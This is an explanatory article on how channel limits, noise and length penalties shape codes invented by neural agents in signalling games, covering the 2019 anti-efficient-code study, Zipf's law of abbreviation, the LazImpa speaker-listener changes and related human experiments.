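# How channel capacity, noise and message length shape the codes that neural agents invent

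## Signalling games and the limits placed on their messages

Emergent communication is a branch of machine learning that studies codes that no person designed. Researchers start two or more neural networks from random parameters and train them together on a task that they can solve only by passing messages. The messages mean nothing at first. If training goes well, the networks settle on a mapping from inputs to messages, called the emergent code. Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026), in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, trace the field to computer simulations of how human language evolved, and date the first deep-learning versions to around 2016.

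The code that emerges depends a good deal on conditions the experimenter sets: how many symbols the networks may use, how large the networks are, whether messages arrive intact, and whether longer messages are penalised. Tightening any of these conditions may lower performance on the task. It may also make the code resemble a human language by some statistical measure, though a person might still be unable to read it.

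### The Lewis game and its neural versions

Much of this work uses some form of the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. *ELCC* (2024), a collection of datasets of emergent codes, reports 43 papers that use minor variants of the game, found in a search that was not meant to be exhaustive. In the game, a speaker observes the state of the world and sends a signal to a listener, who observes only the signal and has to act on it. Both score 1 if the act fits the state and 0 otherwise.

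For example, in April 1775 riders across the river from Boston needed to know whether British troops were coming by land or by water. Paul Revere proposed a lantern signal from the steeple of the Old North church, "one if by land and two if by sea" (Old North, 2020). This example has two states and two signals, and the opposite assignment would have worked just as well.

Revere's party agreed on its code in advance. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, describes what can happen in Lewis's game when nobody does this and there are three states, three signals and three acts. The players may reach a signalling system, in which each state has its own signal and the listener always acts correctly. Any relabelling of the signals would work equally well. But suppose the speaker sends signal 3 in state 1 and signal 1 in both state 2 and state 3,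 leaving signal 2 unused, while the listener answers signal 1 with the act for state 3. The listener then always acts wrongly in state 2, yet neither player can do better by changing alone. Skyrms calls this partial pooling. In simulations of populations where successful strategies spread, a non-negligible share of runs ends this way, even though the game has enough signals, no noise and no penalty for signalling.

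In the neural versions, the players are networks and the signal is usually a string of symbols from a fixed alphabet. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) identifies two common forms. In the reconstruction game, the listener has to output the speaker's input, such as a list of attribute values (colour 3, shape 1, size 4). In the discrimination game, which many papers call the referential game, the listener has to pick the right input from several candidates. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, ran the discrimination game with photographs. The speaker received one target picture, and the listener received the message together with the target and 127 distractors. Because the listener only has to tell the target from the distractors, a discrimination message can omit details that a reconstruction message would need.

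### Training through a discrete message

Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the error and shifts each parameter in the direction that reduces it. This requires every step between parameter and error to be smooth. When messages are discrete, the speaker computes a probability for each symbol and then draws one, and the draw is not smooth. If the probability of a symbol rises from 0.60 to 0.61, the drawn symbol will nearly always be the same as before, so the listener's error does not change and gives the speaker no gradient. The listener can still learn by backpropagation.

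One way around this is to adjust the speaker according to the reward its message earns. Williams (1992) named this method REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. The speaker samples a message, the game returns a reward r, and each parameter w changes by α(r − b) · ∂ln g/∂w, where g is the probability the speaker gave to the message it sent, α is a step size and b is a baseline, often a running average of past rewards. Suppose a speaker with two symbols sends the one to which it gave probability 0.6, the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the baseline is 0.5. Success raises the score behind that symbol by α × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2α, and failure lowers it by the same amount. Williams proved that with a common step size the average update is proportional to the gradient of expected reward, so the method is unbiased. However,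 it has high variance, because a single reward covers a whole string of symbols without identifying which ones helped.

The other way makes the draw itself smooth. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, start from a known trick. Adding random noise gᵢ from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each symbol's probability πᵢ makes the symbol with the largest total an exact random draw. They then replace picking the largest with a blend of all the symbols, in which symbol i has weight yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ). *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) arrived at the same relaxation independently. Lowering the temperature τ brings the blend closer to a single symbol but makes the gradients more erratic. A blend of real numbers can also carry far more information than a symbol, and Havrylov and Titov saw success fall by up to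 20% when they trained on blends and tested on symbols. They instead used the "straight-through" version, which sends a true symbol forward and uses the blend only to compute gradients. Those gradients have some bias, but REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates in their picture game and did better only when messages were one symbol long.

### Bits, channel width and channel capacity

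Codes can be compared in bits, the unit of information theory. The entropy of a source, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the average number of yes-or-no answers needed to identify what it produced. For 1,000 equally likely inputs, that is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Entropy is lower when some inputs are more likely than others. Four inputs with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 have an entropy of 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits for four equally likely inputs. Message entropy is calculated by applying the same formula to messages.

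Mutual information, I(X;M) = H(X) − H(X|M), measures how much of the source a message reveals. It is the uncertainty before the message minus the uncertainty that remains after it. In Skyrms's partial pooling case, if the three states are equally likely, the listener starts with 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The signal identifies the state one time in three, and otherwise leaves two equally likely states, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. An average of 0.67 bits therefore remains, so the code carries 0.92 bits.

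In the reconstruction game, as Ueda and Taniguchi (2023) formulate it in *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE for Natural Word Lengths and Segments*, training maximises the average of log R(x|m), the log-probability that the listener assigns to the true input x after message m. *Emergent Communication* (2022) splits the corresponding loss into information loss and co-adaptation loss. Information loss is the H(X|M) just computed, which falls to zero when every message belongs to a single input. Co-adaptation loss is the mismatch between what the speaker's messages indicate and how the listener interprets them. Neither loss has a term for message length, regularity or human readability, so any unambiguous code that the listener has learned achieves the lowest possible loss.

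Channel width is the number of distinct messages available. An alphabet of k symbols gives kⁿ messages of length n, so ten binary symbols give 1,024, just enough for each of 1,000 inputs to have its own message. If messages vary in length, one symbol has to mark the end. With four ordinary symbols, an end symbol and a maximum length of six including the end, there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 messages. Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, point out that longer messages can differ more from one another, which makes them easier for a listener to tell apart, and a speaker that isn't penalised for length has no reason to be brief.

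Many experiments leave the channel very wide. Havrylov and Titov allowed messages of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000, or about 186 bits. Their speaker did not see the distractors, but even with 14-bit messages spread evenly over the pictures, the chance that any distractor shared the target's message would have been below 1%. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) makes the message space much larger than the set of meanings so that channel width does not affect the result.

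Channel capacity is the most information a channel can carry reliably per use, given its noise. Formally, it is the largest mutual information between the channel's input and output, per use, over all input distributions. If a binary channel flips one symbol in ten at random, its capacity is 1 − H(0.1) = 0.53 bits per symbol. Ten symbols then carry at most 5.3 bits reliably. Distinguishing 1,000 inputs takes at least about 19 symbols, and short codes need more. A channel that deletes one symbol in ten but marks the gap has a much higher capacity, 0.9 bits per symbol.

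### Compositional codes and how to score them

In a compositional code, parts of a message stand for parts of the meaning. Bailey and colleagues use the standard definition from semantics, in which the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Someone who knows "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" can understand "blue square" without having seen the phrase before.

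The usual score is topographic similarity, which uses two distances for every pair of inputs. The first is the number of attributes on which the inputs differ. The second is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one input's message into the other's. The score is the Spearman correlation (a correlation of ranks) between the two lists of distances.

In an example with four objects, code A gives the red circle the message *ac*, the red square *ad*, the blue circle *bc* and the blue square *bd*. Code B is the same except that the messages for the two blue objects are swapped.

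| Pair of objects | Attributes that differ | Message distance, code A | Message distance, code B |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In each column, the four 1s share rank 2.5 and the two 2s share rank 5.5. The mean rank is 3.5, so each 1 deviates from it by −1 and each 2 by +2. The products of the paired deviations sum to 12 for code A and −6 for code B. Dividing by the sum of squared deviations in a column, which is 12, gives scores of 1 and −0.5. Yet both codes carry the full 2 bits and allow perfect play.

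Code B follows rules that a person could learn in a minute. Its first symbol always names the colour, and its second names the shape by a rule that reverses for blue objects. Bailey and colleagues report that topographic similarity gives a code a lower score when a symbol's meaning depends on context, as it does in Code B, when several messages mean the same thing, or when word order is free. All three occur in human languages. The measure also requires a list of the relevant attributes, which photographs don't come with. They still recommend it, alongside tests on unseen combinations of attributes, and 26 of the studies they tabulate use it. A high score is decent evidence of regular structure, but a code with a low score may have a different kind of structure.

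### Two laws with one name

Two further benchmarks come from the linguist George Zipf, and writers often confuse them. Zipf's law of abbreviation is the tendency for frequently used words to be shorter. Under his rank-frequency law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the first, and the tenth about a tenth as often. This second law does not involve length, so a language in which every word had five letters could follow it exactly and show no abbreviation.

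Galke and Raviv describe the law of abbreviation as a power-law relation between frequency and length, which confuses it with the rank-frequency law, the one a power law characterizes. The difference matters in experiments on emergent codes because the designer typically builds a power law into the inputs, making a few very common and most of them rare, and then checks whether the common ones receive short messages. In the first well-known test, from 2019, the common inputs received the longest messages.

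### Four limits

Any unambiguous code satisfies the bare objective, and there are a great many. For example, 64 objects with three attributes of four values each can be paired with 64 three-symbol messages over a four-symbol alphabet in about 10⁸⁹ ways. Each position names one attribute in fewer than 83,000 of these. Training does not pick codes at random, so these counts do not predict how often orderly codes emerge. But anyone who wants to understand the protocol cannot rely on task success to make it orderly. Bailey and colleagues argue that cooperative agents are under pressure to be informative, unambiguous and truthful, and that this makes them well suited to interpretable AI. However, the agents are rewarded for being clear to the listener network, not to a human observer.

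A designer can narrow the choice of codes by restricting the channel or the agents. A narrower channel stops the speaker from giving every input its own name. Restricting agent capacity means limiting how much a network can store or compute, usually approximated by its number of parameters, in the hope that a network with no room for a lookup table will have to find a rule. Bailey and colleagues recount an experiment by Kottur and colleagues (2017) that needed both kinds of restriction, although it limited memory instead of parameters. One network answered another's questions, one symbol at a time, about 64 objects, each a combination of attribute values. With 64 symbols, it memorised the objects and usually failed on new combinations. With 12 symbols, one for each attribute value, it used its memory of earlier turns to give the same symbol different meanings at different points. The network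 used one symbol per attribute value, and in most cases coped with new combinations, only when the experimenters also erased that memory after each turn.

Channels with the same capacity can also differ in message length and alphabet size. For example, a 10-bit message can be one symbol from an alphabet of 1,024 or ten symbols from an alphabet of two. Bailey and colleagues cite evidence that longer messages help compositional codes to emerge, while larger alphabets generally hinder them. Whatever code the agents invent, an overseer can be sure without deciphering it that a 10-bit message conveys no more than 10 bits.

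Another limit is noise, which sometimes changes symbols in transit. A code preserves more of the meaning under noise if similar messages have similar meanings. For example, if the first symbol of *ac* changes to *b*, a receiver using code A understands "blue circle" and still gets the shape right, while one using code B understands "blue square" and gets both attributes wrong.

The remaining option is to penalise messages. A length penalty subtracts α|m| from the objective, where |m| is the number of symbols, and other schemes penalise the information that a message carries. Skyrms's analysis of costly signals shows how such penalties can keep agents from signalling even when both would benefit. In one of his examples there are two states, the rarer with probability 1/3. Sending the signal for that state reduces the speaker's payoff by 0.3, and attending to signals reduces the listener's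 by 0.1. With a background payoff of 1, both players would earn 1.9 by signalling properly and about 1.67 if the speaker always sends the unpenalised signal and the listener ignores it. But a speaker who starts using the penalised signal while the listener is not attending earns less, and so does a listener who starts attending to a signal that never varies.

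## The longest messages go to the most frequent inputs

The law of abbreviation holds widely in human language. *On the class of coding optimality of human languages* (Ferrer-i-Cancho, 2025) reports support for it in 986 languages, about 14% of those spoken. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether two networks with no human language to copy would also develop a code that follows the law. The networks communicated almost perfectly, but their code was anti-efficient. Nearly every message was close to the maximum length, and the most frequent inputs had the longest messages.

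### A vocabulary of 1,000 inputs

The inputs were 1,000 "one-hot" vectors, each a list of 1,000 numbers in which a single 1 identifies the input and the rest are 0. Such inputs have no colour or shape for a compositional code to describe, so a message is more like a name for the input than a description of it. The game drew inputs from a power law in which the r-th most common input had probability 1/(7.49r), where 7.49 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000. The most common input came up 13% of the time, and the rarest a thousand times less often.

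Both agents were LSTMs, networks that process a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory between steps. The speaker emitted symbols until it produced the end symbol or reached the length limit. The listener read the whole message before assigning a probability to each of the 1,000 inputs. Chaabouni and colleagues tried alphabets of 3, 5, 10, 40 and 1,000 symbols and length limits of 2, 6, 11 and 30, and trained each pair on about 1.28 billion inputs. They counted a run as successful if the pair then identified more than 99% of the inputs when tested once on each.

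On average, 25 of 48 runs succeeded in the configurations analysed. Pairs of agents succeeded only when far more messages were available than there were inputs. The main results come from the 30-symbol limit, which easily met this condition. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, that limit allows about 10⁴⁶ messages, or 153 bits, while the inputs need only 10 bits.

### The shortest possible code

Chaabouni and colleagues first calculated how short the messages could be, as a baseline for judging their length. Every message must finish with the end symbol, so an alphabet of a symbols allows (a − 1)ⁿ⁻¹ messages of length n. With three symbols, there is one message of length 1 (the end symbol alone), two of length 2 and four of length 3. The optimal code gives the shortest message to the most common input, the next two to the second and third, and the next four to the inputs ranked fourth to seventh.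 In general, the input of rank r gets a message of the smallest length n for which 1 + (a − 1) + … + (a − 1)ⁿ⁻¹ is at least r. For 1,000 inputs and three symbols, the longest message has ten symbols.

Ferrer-i-Cancho, Hernández-Fernández and colleagues (2013), in *Compression as a universal principle of animal behavior*, prove that a code of minimum average length must obey the law of abbreviation. Suppose input i is more frequent than input j but has the longer message. Swapping their messages changes the average length by (pᵢ − pⱼ)(eⱼ − eᵢ), where p is an input's probability and e is the length of its original message. The first factor is positive and the second is negative, so the swap always reduces the average length, and a code containing such a pair cannot be the shortest.

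With 40 symbols, the optimal code has one message of length 1, 39 of length 2 and 960 of length 3. The mean length, weighted by frequency, is 0.134 × 1 + 0.438 × 2 + 0.428 × 3, or 2.29 symbols per message.

### Random typing as a control

Human languages obey the law without being that short, so Chaabouni and colleagues added a looser benchmark called monkey typing. An imaginary monkey presses keys at random, each with probability 1/a, until it hits the end key or reaches the length limit. The researchers drew inputs one at a time from the power law, without replacement, so common inputs tended to come first. They gave each input whatever the monkey typed, and had the monkey type again if another input already had that message.

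When the keyboard is small, this procedure produces the law of abbreviation. With three keys, the one-symbol message comes up on a third of attempts, while any particular four-symbol message comes up once in 81. Short messages are therefore assigned early, mostly to common inputs, which leaves longer ones for the rarer inputs. Nothing in the process is designed to save effort, which is why several researchers since the 1950s have doubted that the law is evidence of efficiency in human language.

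Ferrer-i-Cancho, Bentz and Seguin (2019), in *Optimal coding and the origins of Zipfian laws*, reply that random typing is itself an optimal code. In the ordinary version, a word's frequency is how often the monkey types it. Longer words are always rarer, so ranking words by frequency also ranks them by length, as an optimal code requires. They are right about the resulting code, but the original doubt remains, because a code can be optimal even if nothing in the process that made it favoured short words for common meanings. Chaabouni and colleagues also used a different version, in which the frequencies are set beforehand and the monkey's code is well short of optimal. With five symbols, it averages 7.56 symbols per message, compared with 3.55 for the optimal code.

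The control also stops following the law when the keyboard is large. With 40 keys, the monkey hits the end key on average once in 40 presses, and 48% of its messages reach the 30-symbol limit. So few messages are short that common inputs are barely more likely than rare ones to get them.

### Messages close to the limit

The trained networks used longer messages than the monkey at every alphabet size tested with the 30-symbol limit. These are the mean lengths, weighted by how often each input occurs:

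| Alphabet size | Optimal code | Random typing | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.55 | 7.56 | 26.98 |
| 10 | 2.82 | 11.27 | 26.73 |
| 40 | 2.29 | 21.30 | 29.40 |
| 1,000 | 1.86 | 29.67 | 29.98 |

For comparison, the 1,000 most frequent words in collections of internet text average 3.68 letters in English and 3.14 in Arabic. The English alphabet there had 30 characters and the Arabic one 59, so the 40-symbol row is the closest match. Messages were also very long when all inputs were equally likely, so skewed frequencies did not cause their length.

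To test whether common inputs have longer messages than rare ones, which a long average alone does not show, Chaabouni and colleagues used a randomization test from the 2013 paper on animal behaviour. The test shuffles the message lengths among the inputs 100,000 times and recalculates the mean length, weighted by input frequency, each time. The left p-value is the share of shuffles with a mean at or below the real one, and the right p-value is the share with a mean at or above it. For example, if three inputs have frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and message lengths 3, 2 and 1, the real mean is 2.5. The other five arrangements all have lower means, so the right p-value is 1/6. That is the lowest p-value possible with three inputs, so a significant result needs a larger set, and 1,000 inputs are more than enough.

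The right p-value was below 0.00001 for the networks with 5, 10 and 40 symbols, while the left p-value was below 0.00001 for English, Arabic and the optimal code. Random typing with 40 symbols had a left p-value of 0.81, so it showed no detectable relation between frequency and length. The networks with 1,000 symbols showed none either, because almost all their messages were at the length limit.

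A significantly high mean is unusual. Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues applied the test to seven human languages and to the calls or behaviour of dolphins, macaques, marmosets, uakaris and ravens. They found no such case, even in the uakaris and ravens, which did not follow the law of abbreviation.

### Where the length comes from

The preference for long messages did not come from the speaker's starting state. Chaabouni and colleagues took messages from 90 untrained speakers of three sizes and found that each symbol was equally likely at every step, just as it is for the monkey. With an alphabet of five symbols, such a speaker averages about 5 symbols per message, and training raised that to 27.

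Untrained listeners, by contrast, may favour long messages. Chaabouni and colleagues fed several codes to 50 such listeners and measured how far apart the listener's memory states were after different messages, because a listener should more easily learn to distinguish messages that produce distant states. The trained speakers' messages produced the most widely separated states. Random typing came close only with 1,000 symbols, when nearly all its messages were also at the length limit, and words from human languages were not easy for these listeners to separate. A listener bias is therefore a reasonable explanation for the long messages, but the comparison does not isolate length, because the trained speakers' messages also differed from the other codes in which symbols they used.

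It also does not explain why the most common inputs should have the longest messages. One plausible reason is that the agents train on them more often. A training batch of 5,120 inputs contained the most common one about 680 times and the rarest less than once on average, so anything that lengthens messages can act far more often on those for common inputs.

Ueda and Washio (2021), in *On the Relationship between Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and Interfering Noise*, identified another cause of long messages in the training method. Chaabouni and colleagues had rewarded the speaker for keeping its choice of symbols uncertain, a common way to encourage exploration. If a speaker has learned to end a message after the fifth symbol, for example, the end symbol is very likely at that point. The reward for uncertainty lowers that probability, so the message tends to continue past that point.

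Ueda and Washio repeated the game with 256 inputs and 40 symbols. With the original reward, messages again averaged close to 30 symbols. When they halved the reward at each successive position, messages became shorter, but only 7 of 16 runs succeeded, compared with all 16 before. Adding a penalty for messages longer than 30 symbols raised the number of successful runs to 11. Even with both changes, more common inputs tended to get longer messages (rank correlation 0.33). The exploration reward therefore explains part of the messages' length, but not why common inputs get longer ones.

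Random noise in the speaker's memory during training weakened the reversal. The correlation fell to about 0.11 with moderate noise and 0.01 with strong noise, while noise in the listener or the channel left it between 0.24 and 0.28. Ueda and Washio suggest that noise in the speaker's memory builds up from step to step and makes long messages hard to produce consistently. However, only 6 of 32 runs succeeded at the strongest setting, and common inputs still did not have shorter messages than rare ones.

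### Long runs of the same symbol

Much of the extra length in the 2019 messages is repetition. In one run with a five-symbol alphabet, the message for the most common input began with a 3 and three 4s, followed by a long string of 1s and then more 4s. The messages for the third and fourth most common inputs had the same first twenty symbols.

Chaabouni and colleagues checked that this did not happen simply because the speaker used a few symbols very often. If symbols followed one another independently, a symbol with frequency p would appear twice in a row with frequency p². In more than 97.5% of runs with the 30-symbol limit, the ten most common symbols all repeated more often than that. Repetition increased with the length limit, and English and Arabic words show no comparable pattern. The researchers did not settle on a cause for the repetition.

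The repeats complicate the idea that messages are long so that they can differ more. Two messages that share their first twenty symbols use little of their length to differ, although the listener could still tell them apart. A person would have to count symbols or read on to where the messages diverge.

### A fixed charge for length

Chaabouni and colleagues penalized long messages by adding α per symbol to the listener's original loss, L, which gives L′ = L + α|m|.

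With 40 symbols and α = 0.5, the mean length fell from 29.40 to 7.22, and the code followed the law of abbreviation, with a left p-value below 0.00001. Message length rose steadily over the 40 most common inputs, then stayed roughly level. The code was still about twice as long as English and three times as long as the optimum.

With the length penalty, runs converged more slowly and fewer succeeded. The number of successes fell further as α rose. With 1,000 symbols and α = 1, the messages came close to the optimal code, but at larger values of α Chaabouni and colleagues could not train the networks to communicate.

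This failure happened even though silence was not the best policy. If the speaker sends only the end symbol, the listener's best option is to guess from the input frequencies, which gives an average L of about 5.2, plus α for the one symbol. An optimal code with 1,000 symbols reduces L to almost nothing and adds 1.86α for length, so its total loss is lower than that of silence for any α below about 6. But training starts with random messages of nearly 30 symbols and a listener whose loss is about 6.9, so with α = 1, length makes up about four-fifths of the total loss. Shortening every message reduces the loss immediately, whereas a shared code takes time to develop. A large α can therefore shrink the messages to the end symbol alone before they carry any meaning. Skyrms's costly signals present a similar obstacle.

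A much smaller experiment also found that unequal frequencies alone do not shorten common messages. In *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents*, Mihai, Weber and Franzon (2026) trained networks to communicate the number of dots in a picture, from one to five, in messages of up to five symbols. A length penalty shortened the messages with little loss of accuracy. But when some numbers had up to seven times as many training pictures as others, the more common numbers did not get shorter messages. Mihai and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an explicit cost for long messages, although their supplementary material lists a small length penalty, 0.005, for those runs. With five inputs and three runs per setting, the experiment could have detected only a strong effect.

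Zhang, Verhoef and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations*, conclude from earlier work that a general pressure to communicate may not be enough to produce Zipf's law of abbreviation, and that agents may need a specific constraint. The simplest such constraint is a fixed penalty on message length. Galke and Raviv describe a later remedy in which the speaker saves effort and the listener guesses before the message ends. Other researchers have traced the law's absence to an assumption, hidden in the training objective, about which messages are likely.

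### People given the same choice

Zipf explained the law by proposing that speakers want to be understood but also want to save effort. Kanwal, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and the Principle of Least Effort*, tested whether people need both motives. They recruited 124 people online and taught them names for two alien plants, one shown 24 times and the other 8. Each plant had its own seven-letter name, *zopekil* or *zopudon*, but half the time it appeared with the short name *zop*, which both plants shared. Only one plant could therefore be called *zop* without causing confusion.

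Participants then named the plants, which appeared in the same three-to-one ratio, under one of four conditions. In some conditions, a partner had to identify the plant from the name. In some, the participant had to hold down the mouse button while the letters appeared one by one, 1.2 seconds apart, so *zop* took 3.6 seconds and a long name took 8.4.

| Partner has to understand | Long names take longer | What most people did | Average letters per name |
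|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | *zop* for the common plant, long name for the rare one | 4 |
| Yes | No | Long names for both | 7 |
| No | Yes | *zop* for both | 3 |
| No | No | Leaned towards long names | Varied |

The averages are for people who followed each strategy consistently. Only both pressures together reliably produced the law of abbreviation. Even then, about a third of participants settled on something else, and a few used *zop* for the rare plant, which is equally clear but averages 6 letters instead of 4. Kanwal and colleagues suspect that an early success with *zop* for the rare plant sometimes became a convention that neither partner could drop without risking mistakes.

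Kuek and Ferdinand, in *Zipf's law of abbreviation and common ground*, repeated the condition with both pressures, using 75 students and a simple word-learning program as the partner. The most popular strategy was again to use *zop* for the common plant, closely followed by using long names for both. When the researchers reversed the frequencies in a second round, participants adapted, but those who believed they still had the same partner adapted less. *Brief at the risk of being misunderstood* likewise presents a model in which people as a group give short forms to frequent meanings, while some individuals systematically depart from the pattern.

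Chaabouni and colleagues compare their networks to the people who needed their partner to understand them but faced no penalty for sending long names. Both used long forms throughout. The comparison is limited because the short name in the human experiment was ambiguous, which gave people a good reason to avoid it, whereas the networks had plenty of unambiguous short messages and still did not use them. The people also did not give the common plant a longer name than the rare one.

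It is less clear whether people need both pressures outside this small lexicon. In *Cultural Transmission Promotes the Emergence of Statistical Properties That Support Language Learning* (Wolters, Kirby and Arnon, 2025), people reproduced sets of sequences in chains, each learning from the previous person's output. The law of abbreviation was present in their output but did not grow stronger along the chain. Wolters and colleagues take this to support the view that pressures on production may be enough to explain the law in natural languages, where the correlation between frequency and length is consistently weak. In the experiment by Kanwal and colleagues, people who were only under pressure to save effort shortened both names, but they had only one short name to choose from and no partner who had to understand it.

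## A speaker that saves effort and a listener that guesses early

In the game that produced the anti-efficient code, nothing rewarded the speaker for stopping early or the listener for guessing before the end. *LazImpa* (Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux, 2020) changed both agents. Its "lazy" speaker is penalized for each symbol once the pair communicates well, and its "impatient" listener has to guess the input after every symbol. Galke and Raviv credit these changes with restoring the law of abbreviation. The changes cut the average message from 29.6 symbols to 5.49, almost exactly the average length of common words in four human languages.

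The rest of the game stayed close to the 2019 version with 40 symbols and messages of at most 30 symbols. Rita and colleagues trained six pairs of LSTMs, each starting from different random parameters.

### A guess after every symbol

An ordinary listener guesses once, at the end of the message, and its loss is the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the true input. The impatient listener assigns probabilities after each symbol, and its loss is the mean over all these guesses:

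L = (1/n) · Σₖ −ln p(x | first k symbols), with k running from 1 to n

Here x is the true input and n is the message length, including the end symbol. The early guesses matter only in training. In testing, the researchers count only the guess after the end symbol.

Suppose three symbols are enough to identify an input, and the listener's loss is 3 after the first, 1 after the second and 0 after the third. If a 30-symbol message opens with these three, the mean loss is 4/30, or 0.13. If they come just before the end symbol, the listener makes its first 26 guesses from the input frequencies alone, at an average loss of about 5.2 each, and the mean rises to 4.6. An ordinary listener would have a loss of 0 in both cases.

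The impatient loss therefore favours early information, but not short messages. If a message of only four symbols began with the same three symbols, its mean loss would be 4/4, or 1, compared with 0.13 for the long message. Once the listener has the right answer, each further symbol adds another correct guess and lowers the mean loss, so shortening the messages requires a separate pressure.

### A penalty that starts late

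That pressure is a charge per symbol that depends on how well the pair is communicating:

α = accuracy⁴⁵ / 10

Accuracy here is the share of inputs that the listener identifies, weighted by how often each input occurs. The high exponent keeps the penalty close to zero for most of training.

| Accuracy | Penalty per symbol | Penalty for a 30-symbol message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0009 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.0099 | 0.30 |
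| 0.99 | 0.064 | 1.9 |
| 1.00 | 0.1 | 3.0 |

The penalty reaches half its maximum only at an accuracy of about 98.5%.

Rita and colleagues introduced the length penalty late because of how ordinary pairs learn. At first, messages were fairly short and accuracy was as low as 13%, which a pair can achieve by always naming the most common input. Messages then grew longer with little effect on accuracy, and the pairs began to succeed only when the average length passed 25 symbols. A strong early penalty would discourage the long messages that seem to help the pair find a shared code. The researchers say other schedules can also work if the agents communicate successfully before the reduction in length begins.

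### Which symbols the listener uses

To find out how much of a message matters, Rita and colleagues replaced one symbol at a time with a random one and gave the altered message to the trained listener. If the listener no longer identified the input, they counted the original symbol as informative. They left out the end symbol and any input the listener had misidentified from the original message. The average number of informative symbols per message is the code's effective length, and the average share of informative symbols is its information density.

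Standard agents sent 29.6 symbols on average, but only 3.33 were informative, and almost all of these were near the end. When the researchers kept only the informative positions, the remaining lengths followed the law of abbreviation and came close to the optimal code. The anti-efficient code was a short, efficient code preceded by about 25 symbols of filler. This fits the 2019 examples in which messages for different inputs began with the same twenty symbols. The informative symbols probably come late because an ordinary listener guesses from its memory state after the last symbol, and recent symbols tend to affect that state most.

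The replacement test can miss informative symbols when a code is redundant. If the listener can recover the input from either of two symbols, replacing one of them won't cause an error, so the test counts neither as informative. A code with deliberate redundancy could score close to zero. The impatient listener's guess can be read after every symbol, which provides a second check. The listener first gave the right answer after 2.74 symbols on average, close to the 2.67 informative symbols that the replacement test found.

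### As short as human words

| Code | Mean length, all inputs counted equally | Mean length, weighted by frequency | Informative symbols per message | Information density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agents | 29.6 | 29.91 | 3.33 | 0.11 |
| LazImpa | 5.49 | 3.78 | 2.67 | 0.60 |
| Four human languages | 5.46 | 3.55 | – | – |
| Optimal code | 2.96 | 2.29 | 1.96 | 1.00 |

The human figures are averages for the 1,000 most frequent words in English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish. LazImpa's code followed the law of abbreviation (left p-value below 0.00001 on the randomization test from the earlier study), and its informative symbols came at the start of its messages. It also lacked the long runs of one symbol, and its symbol frequencies were about as uneven as those of the human languages.

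The near-perfect match in length, 5.49 against 5.46, depends partly on the settings. With an alphabet of 10 symbols, the mean length of LazImpa's messages rose to 10.82, while the optimal code needed 4.08. With a limit of 20 symbols per message instead of 30, the mean length of LazImpa's messages fell to 4.36. The law of abbreviation held in both cases, so that result is much more robust than the match in length.

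LazImpa's messages are still nearly twice as long as the optimum. Part of the gap comes from the uneven use of symbols, so each one carries less information than it could. Rita and colleagues calculated that an optimal code with the same symbol entropy would need about 2.50 symbols to identify an input, slightly below the 2.74 that the listener needed. The rest of the gap is filler, which now follows the informative symbols. Rita and colleagues leave its role open. The dilution of early errors may explain some of it. Rare inputs also probably come up too seldom for the penalty to shorten their messages much. When all inputs were equally common, the mean length fell to 4.27 and information density rose to 0.81.

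Accuracy fell only slightly, but the main score can hide errors on rare inputs. All six runs reached 99% accuracy weighted by frequency, which a pair could do even if it failed on the 70 rarest inputs. When every input counted equally, the pairs identified more than 97.5% on average, or fewer than 25 errors per 1,000 inputs. Chaabouni and colleagues had set a stricter standard for a successful run, so the two studies' success rates are not directly comparable.

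### Either change alone

Rita and colleagues also trained pairs with only one of the two changes.

| Speaker | Listener | Mean length | Law of abbreviation | Position of informative symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | About 30 | Reversed | End |
| Ordinary | Impatient | About 20 | Yes | Start |
| Scheduled penalty | Ordinary | Close to 30 | No | End |
| Scheduled penalty | Impatient | About 5.5 | Yes | Start |

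Impatience alone gave common inputs shorter messages, even though the loss did not penalize length. Dilution may explain this. If the listener recognizes a common input after one symbol, there are few early errors to dilute, so the speaker gains little from a longer message. A rare input that takes three symbols to identify produces more early errors to dilute, so extra symbols help more.

The scheduled penalty alone did not shorten messages, because the ordinary listener relies on symbols near the end. When the speaker starts to cut messages, both accuracy and the penalty drop. For example, if a pair with perfect accuracy began to misread only the most common input, its weighted accuracy would fall to 0.87 and the penalty per symbol would become more than 600 times smaller. The pressure to be brief would almost disappear until the pair had recovered its accuracy, presumably with long messages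 again. With an impatient listener, the speaker can drop symbols from the end without removing information the listener needs.

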